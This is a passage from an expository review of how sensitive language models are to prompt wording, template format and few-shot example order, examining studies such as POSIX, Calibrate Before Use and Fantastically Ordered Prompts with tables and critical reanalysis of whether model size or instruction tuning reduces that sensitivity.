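When synonyms replaced words in the questions, the eight open models with up to 8 billion parameters lost an average of 1.7 points out of 50, and the four with 70 billion or more lost 0.9. But the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, has a large influence, having lost 4.0 of its original 15.7 points. Without it, the small models' average loss is 1.4. The correlation recalculated from the rounded scores is about −0.55, weaker than the published −0.67, and it weakens further to −0.31 without Gemma-3-270M.

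There are exceptions in both directions. Mistral-Large, with 123 billion parameters, lost 2.4 points, a bigger drop than in six of the eight small models. Gemma-3-1B lost only 0.7. With 135 questions and a language model as the grader, many of these differences are small enough to be noise, and only five of the twelve drops are statistically significant.

For choosing a model for this kind of work, the score on the original questions matters more than the drop after rewording. Llama-3.2-3B originally scored 26.6 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 32.7, a gap several times larger than the effect of synonyms on either. Larger models don't always score higher, though: Qwen3-4B scored 34.2 on the original questions and stayed ahead of the 70B Llama after the rewording.

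### Measuring sensitivity without correct answers

Accuracy and flip share don't measure changes in confidence, such as when a model keeps its answer but becomes much less confident in it. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) proposed an index that also measures these changes.

Take N wordings of one question, x₁ to x_N, and let y₁ to y_N be the model's responses to them. The index for that question is

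ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|

where P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives response yⱼ to wording xᵢ, and Lⱼ is the number of tokens in yⱼ. For each response, the formula compares its probability under the wording that produced it with its probability under each other wording. Dividing by Lⱼ makes short and long responses comparable. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the questions in a dataset.

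Suppose a model answers "B" under two wordings of the same prompt, with probability 0.9 under one and 0.45 under the other. Each of the two comparisons gives |log 2|, or 0.69, so ψ is 0.69 even though the answer is the same. A model unaffected by wording scores 0. Roughly, a ψ of 0.1 means that per-token probabilities typically change by 10%, and a ψ of 1.1 means that they typically change threefold.

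Chatterjee and colleagues compared 21 versions of each prompt for three kinds of change: spelling errors, different templates (separators and labels, using the grammar from FormatSpread), and paraphrases of the question by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used prompts from MMLU and 5,000 open-ended requests from Alpaca, a set of instructions such as "Describe the best way to store fresh berries". The table gives the index for each model, and a lower index means the model is steadier.

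| Model | MMLU: spelling | MMLU: template | MMLU: paraphrase | Alpaca: spelling | Alpaca: template | Alpaca: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.089 | 0.896 | 0.102 | 0.257 | 0.355 | 0.185 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.197 | 1.672 | 0.189 | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.281 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.527 | 1.499 | 0.831 | 0.646 | 0.192 | 0.633 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.083 | 1.120 | 0.160 | 0.146 | 0.202 | 0.252 |
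| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.135 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.660 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.057 | 1.160 | 0.093 | 0.141 | 0.177 | 0.225 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.072 | 0.858 | 0.095 | 0.222 | 0.134 | 0.592 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.086 | 1.106 | 0.110 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Llama-3-8B-chat | 0.087 | 1.048 | 0.134 | 0.184 | 0.150 | 0.413 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.065 | 1.222 | 0.108 | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.105 | 1.464 | 0.126 | 0.195 | 0.124 | 0.296 |

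The two size comparisons gave opposite results. OLMo-7B was more sensitive than OLMo-1B in all six columns, and nearly twice as sensitive to paraphrased MMLU questions. Llama-2-13B was less sensitive than Llama-2-7B in every column except the MMLU template, and the same was true of the chat versions. On paraphrases, the 13B Llama was less sensitive in all four comparisons, by 10% to 42%.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, model size made little consistent difference when only the prompt template varied. OLMo scored 1.021 at 1B parameters and 1.029 at 7B, where lower is better. The base version of Llama 2 got worse with size, from 0.729 to 0.851, and the chat version improved slightly, from 0.989 to 0.972.

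Chatterjee and colleagues correctly conclude that adding parameters does not necessarily reduce sensitivity, but the OLMo result may be a floor effect. POSIX does not measure whether answers are right, so a 1B model that spreads its probability fairly evenly over the options, whatever the question, will have a low index.

The differences between base and tuned models are larger than those between sizes. Tuning raised sensitivity to paraphrased Alpaca requests in all five pairs, and more than doubled it for OLMo-7B and both Llama 2 models. It reduced sensitivity to Alpaca templates in four pairs and left the fifth unchanged. Tuned models, then, seem less sensitive to the labels around a request and more sensitive to how the user phrases it. Greater sensitivity to phrasing is not obviously a fault, because a paraphrase can change the request slightly. One paraphrase of "How much do you know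 about Buddhism?" is "Can you share your knowledge of Buddhism with me?", which invites a longer answer.

Chatterjee and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B only on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, to separate the effect of training on example responses from that of training on human preferences. The tuned model's sensitivity index for paraphrased Alpaca requests was 0.267, close to the base model's 0.252 and far below the chat version's 0.660. Most of the increase from base to chat may therefore come from preference training or something else in Meta's recipe for the chat model.

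Adding one solved example to the prompt cut Llama-2-7B's sensitivity index on paraphrased MMLU questions from 0.160 to 0.035, a much larger reduction than came from nearly doubling the parameter count. Second and third examples made little further difference.

### Larger models in the worst-prompt study

POSIX stops at 13 billion parameters, but Cao and colleagues' worst-prompt study includes Llama-2-chat models from 7 to 70 billion. According to Sadrieh's report of their results, the standard deviation across phrasings rose slightly with size, from 0.133 at 7B to 0.156 at 70B, while average performance also rose. The 70B model scored 9.38% on the worst phrasing of each query and 54.86% on the best, a difference of 45.48 points.

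These figures suggest that a larger model isn't always steadier than a smaller one in the same family. They don't show that the 70B model is more fragile, though, because its higher average gave its scores more room to vary. With the worst phrasing, it kept 17% of its best performance, slightly more than either Gemma model did.

### Prompts about images and video

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) gives the clearest case of a very small model swinging more than its larger relatives. The study tested ten models that accept images as well as text on multiple-choice questions, using 61 prompts. The table shows each open model's worst and best accuracy in percent, with the spread in points, calculated from the published accuracies, in brackets. MMStar has questions about single images, and MVBench about videos.

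| Model | Parameters (billions) | MMStar | MVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-1B | 1 | 28.7 to 51.3 (22.6) | 37.0 to 64.0 (27.0) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 8 | 51.1 to 63.1 (12.0) | 59.8 to 71.9 (12.1) |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 38 | 59.5 to 69.6 (10.1) | 68.8 to 73.9 (5.1) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 7 | 56.7 to 61.7 (5.0) | 54.8 to 57.5 (2.7) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7 | 50.9 to 59.4 (8.5) | 61.0 to 66.7 (5.7) |
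| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 8 | 40.3 to 55.5 (15.2) | 39.7 to 55.0 (15.3) |
| Molmo-7B | 7 | 34.1 to 56.7 (22.6) | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 11 | 44.1 to 51.5 (7.4) | Not tested |

Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude from the InternVL family that 1 billion parameters is too few for stability, but that beyond a certain size, adding parameters makes little difference. The first claim is well supported. On MVBench, a prompt that warned of a "strict penalty" for a wrong answer cut the 1B model's accuracy to 37.0%, from 60.6% with the simplest prompt, while the accuracy of the 8B and 38B models changed by half a point or less. When a prompt asked the model to act as a seasoned politician, the 1B model's accuracy on MMStar fell to 28.7%, while the 8B model's stayed at 62.3%.

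Accuracy cannot easily explain the difference on MVBench. The 1B model averaged about 58% there and the 8B model about 68%, so both had plenty of room to vary, yet the 1B model's spread was more than twice as wide. Scoring might explain part of the difference. A program extracted the answer letter, with GPT-4o mini as a fallback, and responses without a clear answer counted as wrong. Ismithdeen and colleagues checked the extraction by hand for the 38B model and GPT-4o and found it was right more than 99% of the time, but a 1B model may be more likely to give responses from which neither method can extract an answer.

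The 8B and 38B models had similar spreads on MMStar, but on MVBench the 38B model's spread was less than half as wide as the 8B model's. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also differed widely from each other. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was steadier than the 38B model on both benchmarks, while Molmo-7B had the same spread on MMStar as the 1B model.

Many of the 61 prompts change the instruction itself, so a swing in accuracy is not always a failure. One instructs the model to act as a careless student who makes frequent mistakes. With this prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on MMStar fell from 53.5% to 28.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 51.5% to 20.1%, while InternVL2.5-8B's barely changed. The two closed models look the most sensitive in the study partly because they followed this instruction.

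### Why wording moves an answer

A simplified account helps explain these results. Suppose a language model gives each answer option a score and picks the option with the highest score. Its margin is the gap between the top two scores. A new wording shifts all the scores a little, and the answer changes when the runner-up gains more than the margin on the top option.

If rewording a prompt shifts the gap between the top two options' scores by amounts that follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the options swap places 31% of the time when the original gap is 0.5, 16% when it is 1 and 2% when it is 2. Halving the size of the shifts has the same effect as doubling the original gap. A larger model could therefore be steadier either because rewording shifts its scores less or because the gap between its top two options is larger.

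The shift-and-margin model also explains why measures of sensitivity disagree. POSIX includes shifts too small to exceed the margin, so the language model in the earlier example has a substantial POSIX score even though its answer never changes. The share of answers that flip depends on both the shift and the margin. Accuracy changes only if the flips favour wrong answers over right ones. A language model that guesses has narrow margins and may flip often, but its accuracy stays at chance.

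#### Where the shift comes from

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analysed the shift mathematically. At each layer, a language model represents the prompt as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two wordings at some layer, and let Δh be the difference h₁ − h₀. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the rest of the network as approximately a straight line near h₀, which gives

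log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh

where y is the next token and g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the log probability of y responds to small changes in each number of h₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this shift cannot exceed ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖, the length of the gradient times the distance between the two hidden states. If two wordings had almost identical hidden states, the bound would be close to zero and the model would have to treat them alike.

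The same step applies to the margin, which is the gap between the top two options. If g is now the gradient of the margin, then within the approximation the answer cannot flip as long as ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ is smaller than the margin.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of two templates grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose through the network. They argue that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, unlike an image classifier, which draws pictures of the same class together over most of its layers.

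They then tested whether the distance causes the difference in output. They ran the model on one wording, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with that of the other wording, and let the computation continue. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log probability between the wordings was 2.49 without intervention, a twelvefold difference in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced it to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters to 0.73.

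This is weaker support for the account than it might seem. Copying one prompt's state into another's computation makes the remaining steps more alike almost by construction, and a later copy leaves fewer steps in which the two can differ. A high upper bound shows only that a large shift is possible. The linear approximation is also most reliable when two points are close together, and hidden states 70 units apart may not be close enough. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

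They make no prediction about parameter count. Within each model family, a higher bound went with a higher score on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Their closest result to an effect of size was in Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2, where replacing a word in the second half of the template moved the hidden states of the smallest models more than replacing one in the first half. That difference disappeared or reversed in the largest models. Among the older families, the second half mattered more at every size in Pythia, and GPT-2 showed no steady trend.

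#### Prompts that score well vary less

The margin, the other half of the account, should make a model steadier on tasks it does well. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. They used Gemini-2.5-flash to write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, which covered tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics. Qwen-plus, a closed model, responded to all 132,000 prompts, and Grok-4-fast graded the responses from 1 to 100.

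Xie and colleagues calculated the mean score and standard deviation over the 11 versions of each instruction. Instructions with higher means had lower standard deviations. The fitted line was mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation (R² = 0.70). They call this a scaling law, but it has nothing to do with model size, since they tested only one model.

Part of the relationship arises because scores are capped. If all 11 versions of an instruction score 95, the mean is 95 and the standard deviation is zero. If one version instead scores 20, the mean falls to 88 and the standard deviation rises to about 22. A single failure can therefore produce the pattern that the line describes, without any deeper link between quality and stability. Some of the variants also do more than reword the request, for example by adding irrelevant background or ambiguity.

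In a follow-up experiment, Xie and colleagues found that the instructions with high, stable scores tended to contain specialist terms and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". They built a program that adds such features to a prompt, for instance by turning "fix the code" into a request to debug the implementation against syntax standards. It cut the variation in scores by 40.7% on code generation. Under the margin model, a more specific request may leave fewer responses that are almost equally likely, so rephrasing it is less likely to change which response the model gives.

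### Size or accuracy?

Neither the margin model nor the Taylor expansion contains a term for parameter count, so size can matter only indirectly, by widening the margins or shrinking the shifts. A language model probably has wider margins on questions it answers correctly. Under the margin model, more accurate language models should therefore be steadier, and two equally accurate ones of different sizes should be about equally steady.

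The MMLU results allow a rough test. Three of the open models that Kostić and colleagues tested scored between 80.0% and 81.4% on the original questions, although they range from 21 to 123 billion parameters. When synonyms replaced words in the questions, GPT-OSS-20b lost 9.6 points, Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 and Mistral-Large lost 9.4. Among these similarly accurate models, a nearly sixfold difference in size had no visible effect. The closed models offer limited further support, with GPT-5-mini scoring 80.0% and losing 9.3 points.

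Original accuracy doesn't fully explain how much a model loses when the wording changes. GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-nano started with almost the same accuracy, 69.6% and 69.9%, but lost 10.2 and 7.8 points respectively. Qwen3-4B lost more than several models that started well above it. Training could cause such differences in several ways. For example, a model that saw the original MMLU questions in training may owe some of its score to familiar phrasing, which synonyms would remove. Kostić and colleagues raise this kind of leakage as a general concern about benchmarks, but their experiment can't measure it for individual models.

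Among the smallest models, size may affect sensitivity to wording independently of accuracy. On MVBench, InternVL2.5-1B swung far more than its 8B relative, though their average accuracies were only about ten points apart. But the audit of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which included a paraphrase among its prompts, found no reliable link between size and spread. Among models with 20 billion parameters or more, there is no sign of a size effect at equal accuracy. None of these studies compares small and large models on questions that both answer correctly with similar margins, which would be needed to separate size from accuracy properly.

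## Does the order of examples matter more to small models?

Small models tend to be more sensitive than large ones to the order of few-shot examples, but the difference is slight among recent models. In 2021, reordering the same four examples could raise a 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from near chance to 93%, while a 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy varied much less on most tasks. In a 2025 study of models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, reordering typically changed accuracy by one to four points, and sensitivity to order varied as much among models of the same size as between small and large ones.

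### How examples steer a model

Solved examples set up a pattern for the model to continue. After two reviews that each end in "Answer: positive" or "Answer: negative", the most likely word to follow a third review and "Answer:" is one of those labels. The examples show which labels exist and what form the answer takes, but they may matter less for teaching the rule that links a text to its label. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which giving the examples random labels did little harm on several classification tasks.

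The model's weights stay fixed while it reads the examples, and its representation of each word can draw on earlier words but not later ones. The first example therefore affects how the model processes the second, but not vice versa, so swapping them changes the computation that produces the answer.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed that the order of examples can greatly affect accuracy. They gave the 2.7B version of GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, one negative and one positive film review from SST-2 as examples. Accuracy was 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3%, about chance, with the positive review first. With four examples, changing only their order moved accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

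"Calibrate Before Use" traced the instability to three biases. Majority label bias favours the label that appears most often in the examples. Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority label bias. When three positive examples came before one negative example, nearly 90% of the model's predictions were negative. Common token bias favours words that were frequent in the training text. On DBPedia, which has 14 equally common categories, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times more often than "artist".

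Of these, only recency bias depends directly on order. It also appears when the model has to recall facts instead of choosing a label. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than that answer was correct, and the last example's answer 16.1 points more often.

### Correcting the bias

Zhao and colleagues found that, together, the biases usually make the model give one label too much probability whatever the input. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 labeled too many reviews positive, but its accuracy would have been 94% if it had answered "positive" only when that label's probability exceeded 68%.

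Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the shift by giving the model an input with no content:

1. Keep the prompt and its examples, but replace the review with "N/A". In their example, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% and "negative" 38.2%, although there was nothing to judge.
2. For a real review, divide each label's probability by its probability for "N/A".
3. Choose the label with the higher result.

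Suppose the model assigns a real review probabilities of 58% for positive and 42% for negative. Calibration changes the answer from "positive" to "negative", because the scores become 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative. With two labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In general, q = softmax(Wp + b), where p holds the label probabilities, W is a diagonal matrix containing one divided by each "N/A" probability, and b is zero. The softmax turns the results back into probabilities without changing which one is highest.

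The table shows the effect on two sizes of GPT-3, averaged over six classification tasks with four examples each. The standard deviations are across five random sets of examples in arbitrary order, so they combine the effects of example order and example choice.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Standard deviation before (points) | Standard deviation after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
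| GPT-3 2.7B | 46.1 | 60.7 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3 175B | 67.2 | 76.3 | 9.8 | 3.8 |

Before calibration, the larger model's accuracy was no steadier on average than the smaller model's. After calibration, it varied half as much as the smaller model's. This suggests that much of the larger model's instability came from a misplaced threshold, which calibration can fix, while the smaller model's instability had other causes too. However, six tasks and five example sets are limited evidence.

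Calibration needs the probability of each label, which some closed models do not supply. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that calibration works less well for classifying several sentences at once when the estimate of the bias is inaccurate.

### Six sizes of GPT

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) made the widest comparison across model sizes in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, testing four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3 on 11 classification tasks. For each task they drew five random sets of examples, usually with four examples each, and tried 24 orders of each set. Cost limited them to two sets and 12 orders for GPT-3 175B.

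The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation in points in brackets. The averages over all tasks come from the tasks' published scores. In Subj, the model decides whether a sentence is subjective or objective, and guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | All 11 tasks | SST-2 | Subj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 51.9 (5.9) | 58.9 (7.8) | 52.1 (0.7) |
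| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 50.7 (7.6) | 61.0 (13.2) | 54.4 (7.9) |
| GPT-2 | 0.8 | 57.5 (9.0) | 74.5 (10.3) | 56.4 (9.1) |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 61.8 (7.0) | 66.8 (10.8) | 59.7 (10.4) |
| GPT-3 | 2.7 | 62.0 (6.3) | 78.0 (10.7) | 49.1 (2.9) |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 80.6 (2.4) | 93.9 (0.6) | 71.2 (7.3) |

Variation across example orders rises with model size up to 0.8 billion parameters and then falls. The smallest model varies little on Subj because it is guessing, which is another case of the floor effect. GPT-3 175B varied less than GPT-3 2.7B on eight of the 11 tasks. On the other three, the 2.7B model did worse than a baseline that always gives the most common label.

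The 175B model's high accuracy explains some of its steadiness, but probably not all. On the four tasks where it scored between 70% and 80%, its standard deviation averaged 4.5 points. The smaller models had seven results in that range, with an average standard deviation of 9.4 points. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Lu and colleagues tried fewer example sets and orders on the largest model, but it is still better evidence for an effect of size than the raw averages.

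Good orders did not transfer between models. One order gave an accuracy of 88.7% on GPT2-XL (1.5B) but only 51.6% on GPT2-Large (0.8B). Lu and colleagues ranked all 24 orders by accuracy on each model and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between GPT-3 2.7B and 175B was 0.05, so the best order for one was almost no help in predicting the best order for the other.

Lu and colleagues also ranked the six possible patterns of labels, such as two negatives followed by two positives, and found no consistency across model sizes there either. If recency bias worked the same way in every model, the same patterns should have done badly in all of them. Most of the failing prompts did produce very unbalanced predictions, as Zhao and colleagues' account implies, but the orders that caused the imbalance differed between models. Calibrating GPT2-XL raised its accuracy a lot, but accuracy still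 varied widely with order.

### Fifteen newer models

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the order of examples matters as much as their choice. They tested 14 open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and the closed model GPT-5-nano. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples, put each set into ten random orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions for all 100 combinations.

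Let a(i, j) be the accuracy with example set i in order j. Order sensitivity is

(1/10) × Σᵢ std[a(i, 1), …, a(i, 10)]

Li and colleagues calculated order sensitivity by taking the standard deviation over the ten orders of each set of examples, then averaging over the ten sets. For selection sensitivity, they held the order fixed and took the standard deviation over the sets. To make orders comparable across sets with different examples, they first sorted every set alphabetically, within each label for classification tasks, and then applied the same rearrangement to each.

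The table converts their figures to accuracy points, so their 0.0223 for Qwen2.5-0.5B becomes 2.23. The means cover seven datasets, five for classification and two of maths problems. The medians come from their results for each dataset.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Order sensitivity, mean | Order sensitivity, median | Selection sensitivity, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 2.23 | 1.3 | 2.45 |
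| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 1.34 | 1.2 | 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 1.29 | 1.2 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 1.19 | 1.2 | 1.55 |
| Gemma | 2 | 2.17 | 1.9 | 2.79 |
| Gemma | 7 | 1.61 | 1.5 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 | 2.04 | 1.9 | 2.09 |
| Gemma-2 | 9 | 1.15 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| Gemma-3 | 27 | 1.57 | 0.8 | 2.62 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 1.84 | 1.7 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 1.52 | 1.4 | 1.72 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 2.77 | 1.1 | 3.93 |
| DeepSeek distill | 1.5 | 3.62 | 3.9 | 3.64 |
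| DeepSeek distill | 7 | 2.87 | 2.6 | 2.81 |
| GPT-5-nano | Unpublished | 2.34 | 1.3 | 1.98 |

Li and colleagues report a "clear trend" in which smaller models vary marginally more with example order, but their means only partly support this. In four of the five families with more than one size, the largest model is less sensitive to order than the smallest, but Llama 3's mean sensitivity rises from 1.84 at 1B to 2.77 at 8B. Across all 14 open models, the rank correlation between size and mean order sensitivity is −0.32, which is not significant.

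Two datasets cause the Llama exception. Llama-3.1-8B had an order sensitivity of 8.8 points on DBPedia and 4.3 on NYT-Locations, which asks where a news story takes place. On the other five datasets, Llama's average falls with size, from 2.0 at 1B to 1.6 at 3B and 1.3 at 8B. On DBPedia, the 8B model averaged 32.6% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the 3B model. A gap that large suggests a cause other than poor understanding of the task, perhaps that the model gave labels in a form the scoring program did not accept, but Li and colleagues don't investigate it.

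The medians are less affected by such outliers, and by that measure the larger models are steadier in every family except Qwen2.5, where sensitivity barely changes with size. Most of the apparent improvement in Qwen2.5 comes from the 0.5B model's wide variation on two news-topic datasets. Using medians, the correlation between sensitivity and size strengthens to roughly −0.55, at the edge of significance for 14 models. There is probably a real trend, but it is weaker and less regular than "clear trend" implies.

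Model family matters at least as much as size. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model is built on Qwen and is the same size as Qwen2.5-7B, but its order sensitivity is more than twice as high. Tuning also complicates comparisons between families, because the Llama models are instruction-tuned while the Qwen and Gemma models have the names of the base versions. Three open models have higher order sensitivity than GPT-5-nano, which Li and colleagues describe as apparently the most sensitive to ordering. Their description holds only when order sensitivity is measured relative to selection sensitivity.

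All of these differences are small in absolute terms. On 500 questions, the standard deviation across orders is 11 questions for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, so the spread over ten orders would be around 7 percentage points for the 0.5B model and 4 for the 7B model. Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 7.5 points over ten formats, though on other tasks and models.

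Some of the variation between orders may be due to chance. If the answers to a tenth of the 500 questions were coin tosses, independent for each order, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points even if no order was better than any other. A larger test set would reduce this chance variation, which makes up a bigger share of the measured sensitivity in models whose accuracy varies less.

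### How much a good order is worth

Searching for a good order helps the weaker models most. Lu and colleagues had each model generate its own unlabelled test inputs, then kept the four orders that made its predicted labels most evenly balanced. Averaged over the 11 tasks, this raised GPT-2 0.8B's accuracy by nearly 10 points and GPT-3 175B's by about 1.

A direct search also works if labelled questions are available. Li and colleagues tried random orders on up to 1,000 of them and kept the best. For classification, 16 to 32 orders were enough to get within 2% of the accuracy of the best order they found using the test answers. But the chosen orders were specific to the dataset. On competition maths, the best order for school maths problems scored 14.5% on average across nine models, compared with 14.8% for a random order and 18.8% for the best order for competition maths.

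*PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) replaces random search with a probability distribution over orders, which is repeatedly shifted towards the orders that score well. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one version of the method beat the static baseline by 2.4 to 3.2 points on average over five classification tasks. The gain was about as large with 32 examples as with four, but it depended heavily on the task. With 32 examples, it was 7.5 points on Subj but only 0.5 on a set of film reviews where the model already scored 92%. The only other model tested was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also small, so the experiment doesn't compare small and large models.

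### Moving the whole block of examples

The closest evidence for newer models of about 70 billion parameters comes from an experiment that moved the examples as a block without changing their order. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested ten open models of up to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks. They placed the same five examples at the start or end of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), or before or after the question in the user's message.

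Larger models generally changed fewer answers when the examples moved. On MNLI, moving the block of examples from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of the answers from Llama 3 3B and under 10% of those from the 70B model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, more than 90% of predictions changed for nearly every model, so size made little difference there. Cobbina and Zhou call the pattern a weak scaling law and note that it does not hold at every increase in size.

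The best position also depended on model size. When the block of examples moved from the start of the system prompt to after the question, the share of improved GSM8K predictions fell from 42% to 11% for the 3B model but rose from 21.5% to 88% for the 70B model. A developer who tunes a prompt on a small model may therefore need to tune it again for a large one.

### Does adding examples help?

More examples seem to make models less sensitive to how the instruction is worded. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 110 billion parameters with 12 prompt templates and zero, one, three, five or seven examples. They kept the examples in the same order, so the experiment measures sensitivity to the instruction, not to example order.

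Their measure, PromptSensiScore, is the average difference in correctness between two prompts for the same question. If a model answers a question correctly under 11 of the 12 prompts, correctness differs in 11 of the 66 pairs, so the question's score is 11/66, or 0.17. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

Without examples, the four models had similar sensitivity scores on CommonsenseQA. Adding examples lowered all four scores, and most of the reduction came from the first example, as it did for Llama-2-7B on the POSIX index. With more examples, the larger models became less sensitive than the smaller ones. On ARC-Challenge, sensitivity fell even though accuracy barely rose, so greater accuracy can't explain the improvement.

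In the rest of the study, size alone did not reliably predict how steady a model was. Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the steadiest of the eight open models, but InternLM2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct came next. Three Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters had similar scores.

Adding examples does not seem to reduce sensitivity to order. Lu and colleagues found that as they added examples to GPT-2 prompts, accuracy still varied widely with order, and sometimes varied more. Scores can also rise and fall with the number of examples. Dwivedi and Soni classified 200 AG News articles using up to eight examples, always ordered by class. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score was 0.53 with no examples, 0.86 with one and 0.55 with eight. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.91 with none, 0.64 with two and 0.78 with eight.

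Majority label bias might explain part of the larger model's drop, because two examples can show at most two of the four topics. But the 8B model did best with two examples, so this bias cannot be the whole explanation.

### Models released in 2026

There seems to be no published test of how example order affects models released in 2026 on ordinary tasks. The closest is *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), which varies the order of 2,000 items to be processed in a single prompt. It tests, among others, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active per token. A model may lose track of items in such a long input, so the study does not show how strongly these models react to the order of a few solved examples.

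## Does instruction tuning make a model less sensitive to its prompt?

Instruction tuning reliably raises a model's average score but doesn't reliably narrow the gap between its best and worst prompts. Tuned models also tend to lose accuracy on phrasings absent from their tuning data. Tuning on several phrasings of each task helps the smallest models most. A correction at inference that needs little compute can reduce formatting effects more consistently than extra training.

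Instruction tuning could raise a model's mean score across prompts, reduce the variation around that mean, or keep its performance consistent on phrasings it never saw in training. These effects are easy to confuse. A model whose mean score rises from 10% to 60% has improved even if the variation doubles, and a model that performs consistently across its training templates may still fail on a user's own wording.

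### Before and after tuning

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, measured models' average scores and how much scores varied between prompts, before and after instruction tuning. They tuned four base models on 48 datasets, including question answering, summarisation and sentiment, then tested them on 11 datasets from task types not in the training data. Each test dataset had 5 to 15 human-written prompt templates. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures how much the generated answer overlaps with the reference answer.

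Scores are out of 100. Each cell shows the mean over all templates, then the scores with the worst and best template for each dataset, and the spread in brackets.

| Model | Base | Tuned on one template per dataset | Tuned on all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.3; 2.5 to 21.8 (19.3) | 51.4; 30.8 to 61.8 (31.0) | 55.4; 40.6 to 63.2 (22.6) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.1; 3.0 to 8.9 (5.9) | 47.9; 21.0 to 62.9 (41.9) | 53.1; 31.0 to 62.3 (31.3) |
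| Qwen3-8B | 43.4; 19.1 to 64.0 (44.9) | 63.4; 41.6 to 75.3 (33.7) | 66.8; 48.5 to 77.0 (28.5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0; 2.4 to 13.8 (11.4) | 63.9; 51.9 to 73.0 (21.1) | 64.2; 45.8 to 72.1 (26.3) |

Tuning on one template raised the mean score in all four models and widened the spread across templates in three. The wider spreads are mostly a floor effect, because those three base models scored close to zero under most templates. The untuned Llama models largely failed to follow the prompt format. Qwen3-8B was the only base model with much spread to reduce, and its spread narrowed by 11 points.

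The ratio of the worst template's score to the best template's score is more informative here. Tuning on a single template raised this ratio from 30% to 55% for Qwen3-8B, from 17% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 11% to 50% for Qwen3-0.6B, but it stayed at about a third for Llama-3.2-1B. By this measure, tuning made three of the four models less sensitive to the choice of template.

### Phrasings absent from the tuning data

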